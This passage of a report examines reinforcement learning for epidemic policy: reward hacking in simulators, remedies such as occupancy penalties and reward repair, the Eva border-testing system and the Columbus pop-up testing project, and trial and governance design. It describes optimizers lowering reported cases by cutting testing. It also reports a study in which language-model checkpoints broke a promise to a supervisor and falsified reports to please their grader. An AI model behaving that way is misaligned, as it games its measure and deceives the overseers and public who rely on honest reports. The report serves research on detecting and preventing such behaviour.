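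In the pandemic setting, the larger networks restricted activity earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. They lost true reward because strict rules were in force while the public could see few signs of an epidemic, and Pan and colleagues thought this might cause unrest.

Many health ministries would call early restrictions good policy. Kwak and colleagues' system also recommended restrictions earlier than governments had imposed them, and nobody described this as a failure. Anyone who gives political cost much less weight could rank the larger networks above the smaller ones. The experiment is convincing evidence that a more capable system can do much worse on a goal its designer left out, but it is weak evidence that early restrictions are a mistake.

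Pan and colleagues also varied how many people the simulated town tested at random. More testing gives the system a more accurate picture of the epidemic, yet its proxy reward hardly changed and its true reward fell slightly. The true reward is the proxy plus political cost, so the drop must have come from political cost. This result doesn't justify testing less. The researchers set the testing rate, and a system that could cut testing to improve its own score might behave quite differently.

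Pan and colleagues found that reward hacking can occur even when the proxy and the true reward are highly correlated. They ran each policy 30 times and found a positive correlation in most settings, including some where the true reward collapsed. The correlation was weaker after training than before, but still high.

### Keeping the policy in familiar situations

Laidlaw and colleagues repeated the pandemic experiment and tested a remedy. They reasoned that designers choose a proxy because it works in the situations they know, so it is most likely to fail in situations that the base policy rarely reaches. Their method, occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), penalizes a policy for spending time in those situations.

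The base policy first runs in the simulator, which shows how often each combination of situation and action occurs. The new policy then starts training on the proxy. A second neural network, called the discriminator, learns to tell the new policy's records from those of the base policy, and its output estimates how many times more common each combination has become. The method subtracts a penalty from the reward that grows with this ratio. Training alternates between the two networks, because every change in the policy changes the records. The policy that results should maximize

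J_proxy(π) − λ × √χ²

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, and χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the new policy's situations and actions differ from the base policy's. Each combination of situation and action has a ratio, which is its frequency under the new policy divided by its frequency under the base policy. χ² is the average of these ratios under the new policy, minus one. If the base policy spent half its days under light restrictions and half under strict ones, and the new policy spends 80% under light and 20% under strict, the ratios are 1.6 and 0.4. Their average under the new policy is 0.8 × 1.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 1.36, so χ² is 0.36.

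The method rests on a proof that the true reward must improve by at least a certain amount:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Both gains are relative to the base policy and in units of each reward's standard deviation under that policy. With a correlation of 0.9, a proxy gain of 0.5 and a χ² of 0.36, the true gain is at least 0.27. If the new policy earns the same proxy gain by spending 20% of its days in a situation that made up 2% of days under the base policy, χ² is 1.65 and the bound falls to −0.07. The true reward might still have improved, but the bound no longer guarantees it.

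The bound doesn't apply if the new policy does something the base policy never did. An agency that has never cut testing would get no guarantee for a policy that does. A well-trained discriminator would penalize the cut heavily, but it would penalize a useful new measure just as heavily. If the agency often cut testing in the past, the penalty would be small, and the main protection would have to come from a low value of r.

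In the pandemic simulator, Laidlaw and colleagues' base policy had a median true reward of −12.26 over five training runs. Optimizing the proxy without a penalty reduced the median to −29.57. Training directly on the true reward, which nobody could do in practice, produced a median of −2.65. The table shows the results with six versions of the penalty. KL divergence is another measure of difference that penalizes rare situations less.

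| What the penalty limits | Chi-squared | KL |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of action in each situation | −12.29 | −12.20 |
| Situations the policy reaches | −10.68 | −10.24 |
| Combinations of situation and action | −11.17 | −11.73 |

All six penalties prevented the collapse. Limiting only the choice of action made the policy about as good as the base policy. Small changes in daily choices can add up, so a policy that is slightly more likely each day to tighten restrictions may spend months at the strictest stage while its action on any single day looks normal. Limiting the situations reached improved on the base policy, but only by 6% to 21% as much as training on the true reward did.

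Even this modest gain may be hard to reproduce. The table gives results for the penalty strength that produced the highest true reward, and Liu, Sun and Zheng point out that a designer who doesn't know the true reward cannot choose the strength this way. An agency would also need to estimate r. To do this, it could run random surveys for several months under its current policy and compare a reward based on reported cases with one based on the surveys.

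Liu, Sun and Zheng instead train a policy to do as well as possible under the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. This changes the penalty slightly and tightens the guarantee. In the example with 80% of days under light restrictions, the minimum true gain rises from 0.27 to 0.31. In the pandemic simulator, their method had a higher average reward than ORPO, with less variation, across a wide range of possible true rewards.

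Another version assumes that the designer knows every quantity that could matter and is unsure only of their weights. It lost much of its advantage when the true reward included a quantity missing from the proxy. An agency that bases its reward on reported cases and has no measure of undetected infections is in the same situation.

Another of Laidlaw and colleagues' settings is closer to a false case count. A simulated robot waters tomatoes, and the true reward depends on how many plants it has watered. The proxy also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, where every plant appears to be watered. Training on the proxy lowered the true reward from 5.86 to 2.35 without a penalty, but raised it to 9.17 with the chi-squared penalty on situations and actions. This is encouraging, but the sprinkler is a single, easily recognized place in a toy world, whereas an agency can lower ascertainment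 gradually and in many ways.

### Repairing the reward

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) corrects the flawed reward, which the methods above leave unchanged, by asking people to compare outcomes. The system first trains a policy on the proxy reward. People then see pairs of simulated epidemics, one under the new policy and one under a reference policy, and say which they prefer. A neural network learns a correction from their answers and adds it to the proxy, and the cycle repeats.

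The training formula favours small corrections and keeps them near zero where people agree with the proxy's ranking. Where people disagree, it mainly lowers the reward of the epidemic they rejected and leaves the other's unchanged. This suits proxies that over-reward a few bad actions, which the researchers think is the usual problem.

In the pandemic simulator, the reference policy imitated real governments' strategies. After two rounds of correction, the reward produced a policy with a higher true reward than any competing method, including penalties like ORPO's and learning a reward entirely from comparisons. The final policy also beat the reference policy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proved that once further corrections stop changing the policy, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes that people never make mistakes and compare every possible pair of outcomes.

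A program, rather than people, generated the experiment's preferences from the true reward, with some random errors. Real officials would have to compare entire epidemics, each with 192 decisions. If they saw each epidemic as a chart of reported cases, they would prefer the one in which testing was cut, and the repair would make the reward worse. The comparisons therefore need to show the simulator's true infections and deaths.

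Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reduces the value of actions whose reward seems unreliable. Several neural networks estimate the value of each action, and several raters score its reward. The system then chooses the action with the highest

score = μ / [1 + λ × (α × σ_m + β × σ_h)]

where μ is the average estimated value, σ_m is the disagreement among the networks and σ_h is the disagreement among the raters. The other symbols are weights. With λ at 2 and both other weights at 0.5, an action worth 10 keeps its full value if everyone agrees. If σ_m is 1 and σ_h is 3, its score falls to 2.

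Singha tested this in small grids containing traps that raised the proxy reward but lowered the true reward. In the largest grid, the method cut visits to the traps from about 4,290 to 274, or by 93.6%. In the smallest, it raised the true return from −19.8 to −4.0. But the raters were programs, and Singha designed one of them to score the traps erratically, which gave the method a signal marking the places it was supposed to avoid.

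A testing cut might produce no such signal. If all the raters see the same falling case count, they will agree that the policy is working, and networks trained on that count will all score it well. The formula also requires μ to be positive. Most epidemic rewards are penalties, so μ is negative, and dividing it by a larger number makes an uncertain action look better. In the example above, an action worth −10 would rise to −2. A designer would have to add a constant to the reward before using the method.

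### Detecting a bad policy from its actions

An agency may also receive a finished policy and have to decide whether to trust it. Pan and colleagues built detectors for this purpose. Each detector compares the unknown policy with one that people have already checked and found acceptable. The unknown policy runs in the simulator, and at every step the detector measures how much the two policies differ in the probability they give each action. It combines these differences over the whole epidemic into a single score, and a high score suggests a problem.

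The researchers measured the detectors' performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen bad policy a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Random guessing would score 50%. On the pandemic task, the three detectors they reported scored 45.2%, 59.5% and 88.1%.

The task included only 13 policies, six of them bad, which gave 42 pairs of a bad and an acceptable policy. The best detector ranked 37 of these pairs correctly and the worst 19. With so few policies, a different set could easily have changed the results. One of the researchers decided which policies were bad by comparing their true rewards. The team left out ambiguous policies, which made the task easier than a real inspection.

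The best detector on the pandemic task uses the range of the differences during an epidemic instead of their average. It may have done well because the bad policies differed from the trusted one mainly in the early weeks, and an average over 200 steps would dilute those early differences. The same detector scored only 57.1% on one of the traffic tasks, so an agency couldn't assume it would work for a new kind of failure.

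These detectors also measure only how different a policy is, not whether it is better or worse. A high score is a reason to look at what the policy does. If the policy controls testing, the inspector should first plot the number of tests.

### A test in which the optimizer controls testing

The pandemic experiments left out political cost, and none of them let the system change how many people get tested, so they provide only indirect evidence about hidden infections. A direct test would need two changes to the simulator. The system would raise, lower or maintain the testing rate each day, as well as the level of restrictions, and a diagnosis would reduce transmission, as in the ten-week example.

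The designer would then train four systems that differ only in the following ways:

| System | Health measure in the reward | Controls testing? | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reported cases | Yes | Whether training finds the testing cut |
| B | Reported cases | No | How well the count works when testing is fixed |
| C | True infections | Yes | The best result to expect |
| D | Infections estimated from a weekly random survey | Yes | Whether a realistic measurement solves the problem |

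The same penalty for restrictions would apply to all four. Tests would be free in the first round, because a cost would be a legitimate reason to carry out fewer of them. A second round could add that cost.

System A has exploited its reward if it results in fewer reported cases than system B but leaves more people infected. Comparing A only with the starting policy could miss this, because A might still improve on that policy, as the closure combined with the testing cut did. The designer should keep counting infections for several weeks after scoring ends, because a late testing cut can cause infections after that point. In the ten-week example, the plan with the fewest reported cases cut testing only in the last six weeks.

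Some of these checks don't require training a system. The designer can write a policy by hand that reduces disease testing, run it in the simulator and compare it with a closure policy. If reducing testing leads to fewer reported cases but more infections than the closure does, the reward is hackable as Skalse and colleagues define it. Training a system then shows how easily it learns to reduce testing.

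Detecting rare failures requires many training runs. If the optimizer learns to cut testing in one run out of ten, a set of five runs, the number Laidlaw and colleagues used, would miss the failure 59% of the time. A set of thirty would miss it about 4% of the time. The designer should also repeat the test with different assumptions about how much a diagnosis reduces transmission, and with larger networks, because Pan and colleagues saw sudden changes as networks grew.

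If system A kept testing people in every run, even though a handwritten policy that cut testing would have earned more reward, the danger would be smaller than the calculation for the town suggests. If it did cut testing, those runs would provide realistic bad policies for testing the detectors and penalties.

### Language models that favour their grader

Language models that recommend policy may learn general habits from their training, such as favouring whatever is rewarded by their grader, the automated process that scores their answers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, tested whether reinforcement learning produces this habit. They studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training.

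A model that follows its developers behaves the same as one that follows its grader when the developers want what the grader rewards, so the researchers created a conflict between the two. They trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Putting the claims in the prompt would have been simpler, but a model might have treated them as false or recognized the test.

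Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, although completing its task meant breaking the promise. Late in training, the copy whose documents described a grader that rewarded task completion broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy whose documents described a grader that rewarded honesty. Early in training, the figures were 40% and 24%. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model faced negative consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports.

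This is good evidence that reinforcement learning made the model more sensitive to what its grader rewards, because the two copies differed only in the documents. In 14 programming tests, the model's preference for the grader over other authorities also grew during training, while its preferences among users, company leaders and the law changed much less. Reading that the grader rewarded honesty made the late version honest. It broke its promise about as often before it saw any documents as after reading that the grader rewarded task completion, so the documents did not teach it to deceive.

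The percentages come from unfinished versions of an older model in artificial situations, so they can't predict how often a current model would mislead a health agency. But an agency could use the same method on a model it plans to consult. It would train one copy on documents in which evaluators score advice by reported cases and the health ministry wants fewer infections, and another copy on documents in which the two goals are swapped. Both copies would advise on the same simulated outbreak, including how many people to test. If the first copy recommended much less testing than the second, its advice would depend more on how evaluators score it than on what the ministry wants.

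## Trying the system in the field

A simulator can show whether a system exploits its reward, but not how well it works when laboratory results are late, supplies are scarce or officials are sceptical. Two teams have used reinforcement learning to direct real COVID-19 testing, one at Greece's borders and one in Columbus, Ohio. Their systems selected whom or where to test, while officials decided on restrictions. *Reinforcement learning for policymaking in epidemic control* (Bolshov and Chumachenko, 2026) reviewed 13 studies of systems that choose restrictions, all of them simulations.

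### Eva at the Greek border

When Greece reopened to tourists in the summer of 2020, it could test only about one arriving household in six. The government first planned to pick travellers at random. From 6 August until about the end of October, a system nicknamed Eva picked them instead, at all 40 airports, seaports and land crossings. According to Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues in *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*, Eva was meant to find infected travellers who had no symptoms and to give officials current estimates of infection among arrivals from each country.

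Every household had to submit a form at least 24 hours before arrival. The form gave the household's country and region, the age group and sex of the person filling it in, and the place and date of entry. Each day in August and September, Eva processed about 42,000 forms and assigned about 5,400 tests. Travellers selected for testing isolated for one or two days while they waited for a result. Those who tested positive went into quarantine, and officials traced their contacts.

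Laboratory capacity limited testing. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues explain in *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions* that new equipment would have taken three to six months to obtain and set up, and that the authorities had not approved rapid tests. Greece hired 32 laboratories and planned to use at most 80% of each one's capacity, so that results would still arrive quickly when something went wrong. The government's experts also allowed laboratories to mix samples from five people and test the mixture. If 2 in 1,000 travellers are infected, testing 1,000 people this way takes 200 mixed tests and about 10 individual retests.

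### Estimating infection in each group of travellers

Dividing travellers by region, age group and sex would have created more than 500,000 groups, most of them nearly empty, so Eva first grouped them by country. Once a week it ran a LASSO regression, a statistical method that discards weak predictors, to find regions whose travellers tested positive more often than expected from their country's rate. Each of these regions became its own group. Age and sex never proved useful, probably because one person filled in the form for a whole household.

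Even whole countries had too few tests for a simple estimate. About 0.2% of travellers were infected, and the typical error in a country's raw share of positive tests was 1.8 percentage points, nine times as large. Eva therefore combined each group's results with the average for similar groups:

estimate = [n / (n + S)] × group's positive share + [S / (n + S)] × average share

Here n is the number of test results from the group over 14 days, and S sets how much weight the average receives. Eva calculated S from the data. Suppose S is 300 and the average share is 0.2%. A country with one positive in 50 tests has a raw share of 2%, but its estimate is 0.46%. If it had 100 positives in 5,000 tests, the raw share would be the same, but the estimate would be 1.9%.

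The team rejected a more complex machine-learning method because its estimates were erratic. When they added a single positive test from one country to the data, the method cut another country's estimate by 81% and multiplied a third country's by six. Officials used the system's estimates to set entry rules, so they needed to be able to understand why an estimate changed.

### Choosing whom to test

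Eva's task was a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who must choose among slot machines with unknown payouts. Testing the groups with the highest estimated infection rates finds the most infections today. But if a system tests only those groups, it soon has no recent results from the others and will miss a sudden rise there.

Eva gave each group a score, called an optimistic Gittins index, that rises with both the estimated infection rate and the uncertainty about it. It assigned a test to the group with the highest score, updated that score, and repeated this until it ran out of tests or travellers. It picked travellers within each group at random.

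Eva had to assign the whole day's tests in the morning, while results from the previous two days were still missing. A standard method would keep sending tests to an uncertain group until the first results came back, and might waste thousands of tests by then. Eva instead treated each assigned test as if its expected result had already arrived. For a group with an estimated rate of 0.2%, every assigned test counted as 0.002 of a positive and 0.998 of a negative. This left the estimate unchanged but reduced the uncertainty, so the group's score fell and Eva assigned tests to other groups.

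Bastani and colleagues recalculated the assignments for 1 September without the adjustment and found a large difference. The system would have tested about 30% of arrivals from a country with 2.89 infections per 1,000 travellers, and more than half of those from a country with 0.54 per 1,000. With the adjustment, it tested nearly everyone from the first country and very few from the second.

Each entry point also had its own daily supply of tests. When several entry points had travellers from the chosen group, Eva used the one with the most tests left, which saved tests at small ports for rarer groups. Still, on one day the group with the lowest risk received many tests because its members landed at an airport with unusually large capacity.

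The team tuned the system so that every group with enough arrivals received at least 500 tests per fortnight, which they considered roughly enough to distinguish an infection rate of 0.5% from one of 0.1%. That is optimistic, because 500 tests would find no positives about 8% of the time in a group with a rate of 0.5%, and at least one positive about 39% of the time in a group with a rate of 0.1%.

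For most of the season, about 40% of tests went to travellers whom a system designed only to find that day's infections would have skipped. Some officials at first considered these tests wasteful. The team persuaded them otherwise with charts showing the wide margins of error for rarely tested groups, any of which might have been risky.

### How many more infections Eva found

Greece used Eva at every border crossing at once, so none could serve as a comparison. Bastani and colleagues instead estimated how many infections other ways of choosing travellers to test would have found. They compared Eva with random testing and with three policies that tested travellers in proportion to their country's reported cases per person, deaths per person or test positivity. The table shows how many infections Eva found for every infection each alternative would have found.

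| Alternative | August and September | October |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1.85 | 1.36 |
| Reported cases | 1.45 | 1.09 |
| Reported deaths | 1.37 | 1.13 |
| Test positivity | 1.25 | 1.14 |

The method, inverse propensity weighting, reuses the infections Eva found. For each group, it multiplies the number of positives by the chance that the alternative would have tested a member of the group, then divides by the chance that Eva did. The next table shows this calculation for an invented border with 17,000 tests for 100,000 arrivals, assuming that tests are always right.

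| Group | Arrivals | Infected | Tests by a targeting system | Infections found | Estimate for random testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 10,000 | 100 | 8,000 | 80 | 17 |
| Low risk | 90,000 | 90 | 9,000 | 9 | 15 |
| Total | 100,000 | 190 | 17,000 | 89 | 32 |

The system found 80 infections by testing 80% of the high-risk group. Random testing would have reached 17% of that group and found 80 × 17/80, or 17 infections. In the low-risk group, the system found nine infections by testing only 10%, so random testing would have found 9 × 17/10, or about 15. In total, random testing would have found about 32 of the 190 infected travellers on average.

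These conditions suited Eva unusually well. It chose travellers at random within each group, so the researchers could calculate each traveller's chance of being selected, and border guards tested only 0.6% of arrivals on their own initiative. The comparison with public data also favoured the alternatives, because it used figures that had later been cleaned up.

The margins of error are wide, partly because the researchers calculated them cautiously. For the comparison with random testing in August and September, the 95% range runs from about 1.4 to 2.7. The advantage over the positivity policy could have been as small as 2%. In October, Eva still beat random testing, but its lead over the three policies based on public data was within the margin of error. Greece tested 31% of arrivals that month, up from 18%, and targeting matters less as more arrivals are tested, until it makes no difference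 when everyone is.

### What reported data revealed about travellers

The European Union based its travel rules on countries' reported figures, so the team checked whether those figures could identify risky arrivals. They trained a model to predict whether more than 0.5% of a country's travellers were infected, using 14 days of reported cases, deaths, tests and positivity. Four versions of the model had an AUROC (the chance of ranking a risky country above a safe one) between 50.4% and 52.3%, hardly better than guessing. A fifth version, which could also learn a separate adjustment for each country, reached 62.2%. This suggests that the same reported figures corresponded to different infection rates among travellers from different countries.

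Reported cases also lagged behind infection among travellers. The delay that best matched the two was most often nine days, but it was about one day for some countries and 16 for others. In the raw data, 51% of daily test figures between mid-April and early July 2020 were missing or unusable, and Spain once reported roughly minus 2,000 deaths in a day to correct an earlier total.

This is good evidence against setting border rules from reported cases alone, but weaker evidence about how well cases track infection inside a country. Tourists differ from people who stay at home. The German visitors to Greece, for example, were younger than German adults in general. The model also had to predict Eva's estimates, which were uncertain for countries with few travellers, so some of its failures may reflect errors in those estimates instead of flaws in the public data.

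### Pop-up testing in Columbus

*Using Bandit Algorithms to Maximize SARS-CoV-2 Case-Finding* (Rayo, Faulkner and colleagues, 2023) describes a much smaller project in Columbus between August and October 2021. The team held 16 pop-up testing events at libraries, community centres, cinemas and shelters, and offered gift cards or home tests to people who came.

Their algorithm used Thompson sampling, another solution to the bandit problem. It kept a range of plausible positivity rates for each site, drew one rate at random from each range, and sent the team to the site with the highest draw. The results then narrowed that site's range. A site with a low average but few past tests has a wide range, so it sometimes gets the highest draw, and the algorithm keeps gathering data on sites that look unpromising.

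The algorithm chose the sites only in the last two weeks, when it picked four of seven library branches, each once. Its first choice was the branch with the lowest expected positivity, 5.5%. According to the paper's abstract, the algorithm directed testing to places with higher yields over time, but four visits to four different branches can't show that.

The test results are also inconclusive. In the final period, 6 of 106 tests (5.7%) were positive, compared with daily rates of 8.9% to 10% in the surrounding county. Rayo and colleagues point out that most of their visitors had no symptoms, while other sites mainly tested people who did. Among visitors with symptoms, 4 of 23 (17%) tested positive, but with so few people the true rate could be from about 5% to 39%. There was also no comparison group.

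The study is more informative about practical problems. The Ohio National Guard, which carried out the tests, needed three days' notice, so the algorithm could not react day to day as intended. Residents also heard about events only a few days ahead. Six of the 16 events missed the target of about 20 tests, and attendance ranged from 0 to 56. Even so, the project cost less than $10,000, with partners supplying the tests and staff, and 55% of the participants who gave their race were African American. Rayo and colleagues state that measuring effectiveness would take a large trial that randomizes whole sites or areas.

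### Finding infections is a different goal from preventing illness

Both systems earned more reward by finding more infections, so the reward did not encourage hiding any. But finding more infections raised the reported count, which would have given an official judged on lowering that count a reason to switch the systems off.

A system rewarded for finding infections can score higher by letting them spread first, but neither of these systems could easily do that, because neither set restrictions. Greece came closer to this problem with its "grey list" of countries whose travellers needed a negative test before departure. Eva's estimates helped officials choose ten countries for the list. A week after a country joined, arrivals from it were about 39% lower than expected and the infection rate among those who arrived was 44% lower. The early listings kept out additional infected travellers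 equal to about 6.7% of the number Eva found at the border in August and September. Scoring the whole border programme on infections found would have counted this benefit as a loss. Officials made the final decision on each country, so Eva could not itself keep a country off the list to find more infections.

Neither study measured illness or deaths averted. In Greece, many infected travellers still got through. Testing arrivals at random catches about the same share of infections as the share of people tested. Eva caught 1.85 times as many, so it would have found roughly a third of infected arrivals in August and September. One of Eva's designers told USC (2021), "I believe we saved lives". That may be true, but how many further infections Eva prevented is unknown.

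Virus genomes provide some indirect evidence. Kostaki, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Molecular Epidemiology of SARS-CoV-2 in Greece*, estimated that 41% of sampled infections in March 2020 came from abroad, compared with 11.5% from April to June, under strict travel rules, and 8.8% from July to September, after reopening. They concluded that screening and other measures had prevented imported cases from spreading. Several of them had also worked on Eva.

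The share of imported infections can fall even while their number rises. Multiplying these percentages by Greece's diagnosed cases gives about 215 imported infections from April to June and about 1,400 from July to September, although part of that increase comes from wider testing. More than 90% of the genomes came from the Athens region and only four from the Aegean islands, where many tourists go. Eva also began five weeks into the last period. Warm weather may have helped too, as *Does tourism affect the long term course of COVID-19 pandemic* suggests for Crete, where visitors spent much of their time outdoors. A before-and-after comparison can't separate these causes.

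### How targeted testing distorts later estimates

A system that targets its tests well can make the epidemic look worse than it is. At the invented border, 0.19% of arrivals are infected, but 89 of 17,000 tests are positive, or 0.52%. If the system improved and tested everyone in the high-risk group, positivity would rise to 0.63% with no change in infections. An official who mistook this rise for an increase in prevalence might close the border.

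The analyst can correct this by weighting each positive result by the inverse of the person's chance of being tested. The 80 high-risk infections each count 1.25 times and the nine low-risk infections each count ten times, which gives 190, the true number. The correction fails if some group had no chance of being tested, because that group has no positive results to weight.

Chance can also mislead a system that learns from results as they arrive. Suppose 0.5% of a group is infected and the first 200 tests find nobody, which occurs 37% of the time. A system that follows the results too closely will stop testing the group, so the low estimate will persist. If the early results are too high by chance, the system will test the group more, and the extra tests will correct the estimate. Underestimates of a group's risk therefore last longer than overestimates.

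Eva's minimum of 500 tests per group reduced this problem. A simpler safeguard is to reserve a fixed share of tests for people drawn at random from all arrivals, and to estimate overall prevalence from those tests alone. The algorithm's choices then can't affect the estimate. A tenth of Eva's tests would be 540 a day. Since random tests found 54% as many infections as Eva's did, assigning that tenth at random would have lowered the number of infections found by less than 5%.

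The drawback is a less precise estimate. If prevalence were 0.2%, the reserved tests would find about 15 infections over two weeks, but chance alone could easily make that 8 or 23. The tests would detect a tripling of infections but would probably miss a 25% rise.

A random share also represents only the people it is drawn from. Greece had a nearly complete list of arrivals because the form was compulsory. In Columbus, picking library branches at random would have measured positivity only among people who chose to visit a testing tent. Estimating it for the whole city would have required surveying a random sample of residents.

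### Running silently beside officials

A system that recommends closures is harder to try out than one that assigns tests, because a bad recommendation can harm a whole region. A cautious trial would begin by running the system without showing officials its recommendations. Every Monday the system would receive the same figures as officials, with the same gaps and delays, and record a recommendation. Someone outside the project would store each recommendation with the exact data used to produce it.

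Running this trial for three months in 24 regions would produce about 300 recommendations. They would show whether the system stops working when a laboratory misses a deadline, and whether it reverses its advice when last week's figures change. The team could also feed it a separate copy of the data containing an error like Spain's negative death count. Such problems are likely, because most of the simulated systems in the review by Bolshov and Chumachenko relied mainly on the number of people in each state of health, which real officials never have.

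The system should also predict infections four weeks ahead under the restrictions that officials actually chose, so that a random survey can check the predictions. A survey can't show what would have happened under the system's own advice, because nobody followed it. Even if the advice matches what officials chose, it may not be good, since both may be based on the same misleading case count.

### Evaluating the system on past decisions

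The team probably can't replace the trial by applying Eva's weighting method to old records. The method worked for Eva because it tested thousands of travellers a day, each with a known chance of selection, and because testing one traveller didn't change whether the next was already infected. Decisions about restrictions are few, and each affects infections for months.

For a series of decisions, the weight is a product with one factor per decision:

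weight = [p(1) / q(1)] × [p(2) / q(2)] × … × [p(T) / q(T)]

Here p(t) is the chance that the new system would have taken the action recorded in week t, q(t) is the chance that officials would have taken it, and T is the number of weeks. Suppose officials were equally likely to close or stay open each week, and the new system always makes one definite choice. A region's ten-week record would then have a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching the system's choices. With records from 100 regions, there would probably be no match.

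In reality, nobody knows q, because officials acted on information that may not be in the records, such as a call from a worried hospital. Suppose 50 of 100 districts had such a warning and 40 of those closed, while 10 of the 50 districts without one did. Say a closure reduces deaths from 20 to 15 in a district with a warning and from 4 to 3 in a district without one. The closed districts would average 12.6 deaths and the open ones 7.2. An analyst who didn't know about the warnings would conclude that closures increase deaths, although each closure prevented a quarter of the deaths in its district.

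A simulator can fill in the missing outcomes, but then its assumptions largely determine the answer. If the records contain reported cases instead of infections, both methods will favour whatever was done in places that cut testing. Past decisions can be used to reject a system that would have kept bars open while hospitals overflowed, but they can't be used to show that a system makes better decisions than officials.

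### Introducing the system region by region

A staggered rollout lets the team compare regions that receive the system's recommendations with regions that don't yet. The team could divide 24 regions into four groups of six and draw lots for the order. For the first eight weeks, officials everywhere decide as usual. The first group then starts receiving recommendations, and another group joins every eight weeks, so all regions have them from week 33.

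Analysts would compare regions with and without the system during the same weeks, so that summer weather or a new variant affects both groups. Bolshov and Chumachenko warn that changes in public behaviour and new variants make it hard to tell whether a policy caused a fall in transmission. Random ordering prevents these influences from systematically favouring one group, though it doesn't remove them.

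Officials could reject the system's recommendations, but the analysis should count every region as having the system from its assigned starting date, whether or not its officials follow the advice. Regions that comply may have better hospitals or calmer politics, so comparing only those regions with the rest could confuse the effects of these differences with the effect of the system. Counting every region would measure the effect of giving officials the system, which is what a government would want to know before buying it.

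The number of regions matters more than the number of residents, because people in the same region share the same restrictions and the same outbreak. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of people measured per region and ρ is how strongly their outcomes are correlated. If a survey tests 2,000 people in each of 24 regions and ρ is 0.005, its 48,000 swabs are worth only about 4,400 independent ones. Adding regions would help much more than adding swabs.

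### Spillover between regions

Infections cross regional borders, so the system can also change infections in regions that don't use it, which distorts comparisons with them. Suppose two regions would each have 100 infections, and a closure in one cuts infections by 20% there and by 10% next door, because fewer commuters carry the virus. The regions then have 80 and 90 infections, and the apparent benefit is 11%. If residents instead drive to bars in the next region and raise infections there by 10%, the regions have 80 and 110, and the apparent benefit is 27%.

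To limit spillover, the team can put regions with heavy commuting between them in the same group, so that they switch together. It can also leave border districts out of the main comparison and report them separately. Both methods reduce the amount of usable data. Laboratories can also cause spillover if extra tests for one region delay results in another.

Grouping connected regions may also make the system itself work better. In one study that Bolshov and Chumachenko describe, Libin and colleagues simulated influenza in 11 closely linked districts of Cornwall and Devon. A joint plan for closing schools led to fewer infections than separate plans for each district.

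### Fixing the outcomes in advance

The team should publish its measure of success before random assignment, so that it can't later choose whichever measure makes the system look best. With ten independent outcomes and the usual 5% significance threshold, a system with no effect has a 40% chance of appearing to improve at least one.

Where death registration is reliable, a suitable main outcome would be deaths from all causes, compared with a baseline specified in the plan. Infections found in a random survey would give an earlier signal. Deaths trail infections by almost a month, so analysts should leave out the first four weeks after each group switches and keep counting deaths for at least a month after the trial ends. They should also record missed hospital care and days of lost schooling, since a system that prevents infections can still do too much harm in other ways.

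The results should also include reported cases and the number of tests, but as a check on how the system works. If reported cases fall in the regions using it while the survey finds no fewer infections, the system has probably lowered the count without slowing the epidemic. For the main trial, an independent body should set testing levels in every region, so that neither the algorithm nor the officials it advises can lower the count by closing test sites. The rules for approving the system or stopping the trial early also need to be set before the main trial begins.

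## Setting the conditions for use

A health department that wants to use a learned optimizer should need permission from a body that did not build the system and will not run it, such as an independent board that answers to the legislature. This body decides whether the system may advise officials, on which measures, and what would end the permission.

The conditions for using AI in public health can't rely on a record of success elsewhere. *Impact, use, and implications of artificial intelligence in public health decision making*, a review of AI in decisions by elected officials, found only seven studies, all about COVID-19. None compared outcomes with and without AI or measured how much its output influenced decisions. *The Current Roles of AI in Public Health Practice* (Harrison, 2026) looked beyond outbreaks. It screened 5,400 records and found eight reports of AI in use, most about chatbots,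 symptom checkers and summaries of research. The conditions therefore have to limit the harm if a system performs worse than its builders expect.

### Choosing the objective and measuring the result

Elected officials should choose the objective, because it determines how many deaths a region will accept to keep schools and businesses open. Iannucci and colleagues used illustrative weights in their model of England and left the final choice to policymakers. If policymakers don't choose their own weights, the illustrative ones become policy by default.

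The approving body should ask for the objective to be stated in ordinary units, for example that restaurants should close for a week if this prevents at least ten deaths. The operator then has to show, with several worked cases, that the reward function implies the same trade-off. Any later change to the weights should go back to the elected officials for approval. Otherwise an operator could raise the weight on business losses during a wave without anyone outside the project noticing.

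A separate body should measure the result. It needs its own budget, access to raw laboratory records and the right to publish without permission. When the Robert Koch Institute suspected German hospitals of misreporting free beds, it told the health ministry, which did not inform the states. The British statistics regulator could object in public to the government's test totals, and its objections led to clearer definitions, but only after the deadline had passed.

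The survey's funding matters as much as its independence. Britain's main infection survey published its last weekly results in March 2023. An optimizer still in use after that would have had no comparable check, apart from a winter study that ended a year later. Permission to use the optimizer should therefore end on the day the survey's funding ends.

### Keeping the system away from the count

The optimizer should not control testing, case definitions or the timing of reports. This prevents the failure in the town example, where cutting testing scored better than a closure. For the same reason, the contractor that runs the system should not also run the laboratories.

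The rule would stop the system from recommending more testing, which can slow an epidemic. One compromise is to let the system recommend extra tests but never fewer. However, if it recommends 5,000 extra tests a day in March and lets the recommendation lapse in April, the count falls just as it would after a cut. The measuring body can prevent this by keeping the minimum number of tests and the criteria for getting one fixed throughout the period. A system built to assign tests, as Eva was in Greece, necessarily controls them, so nobody should judge it by whether the case count falls.

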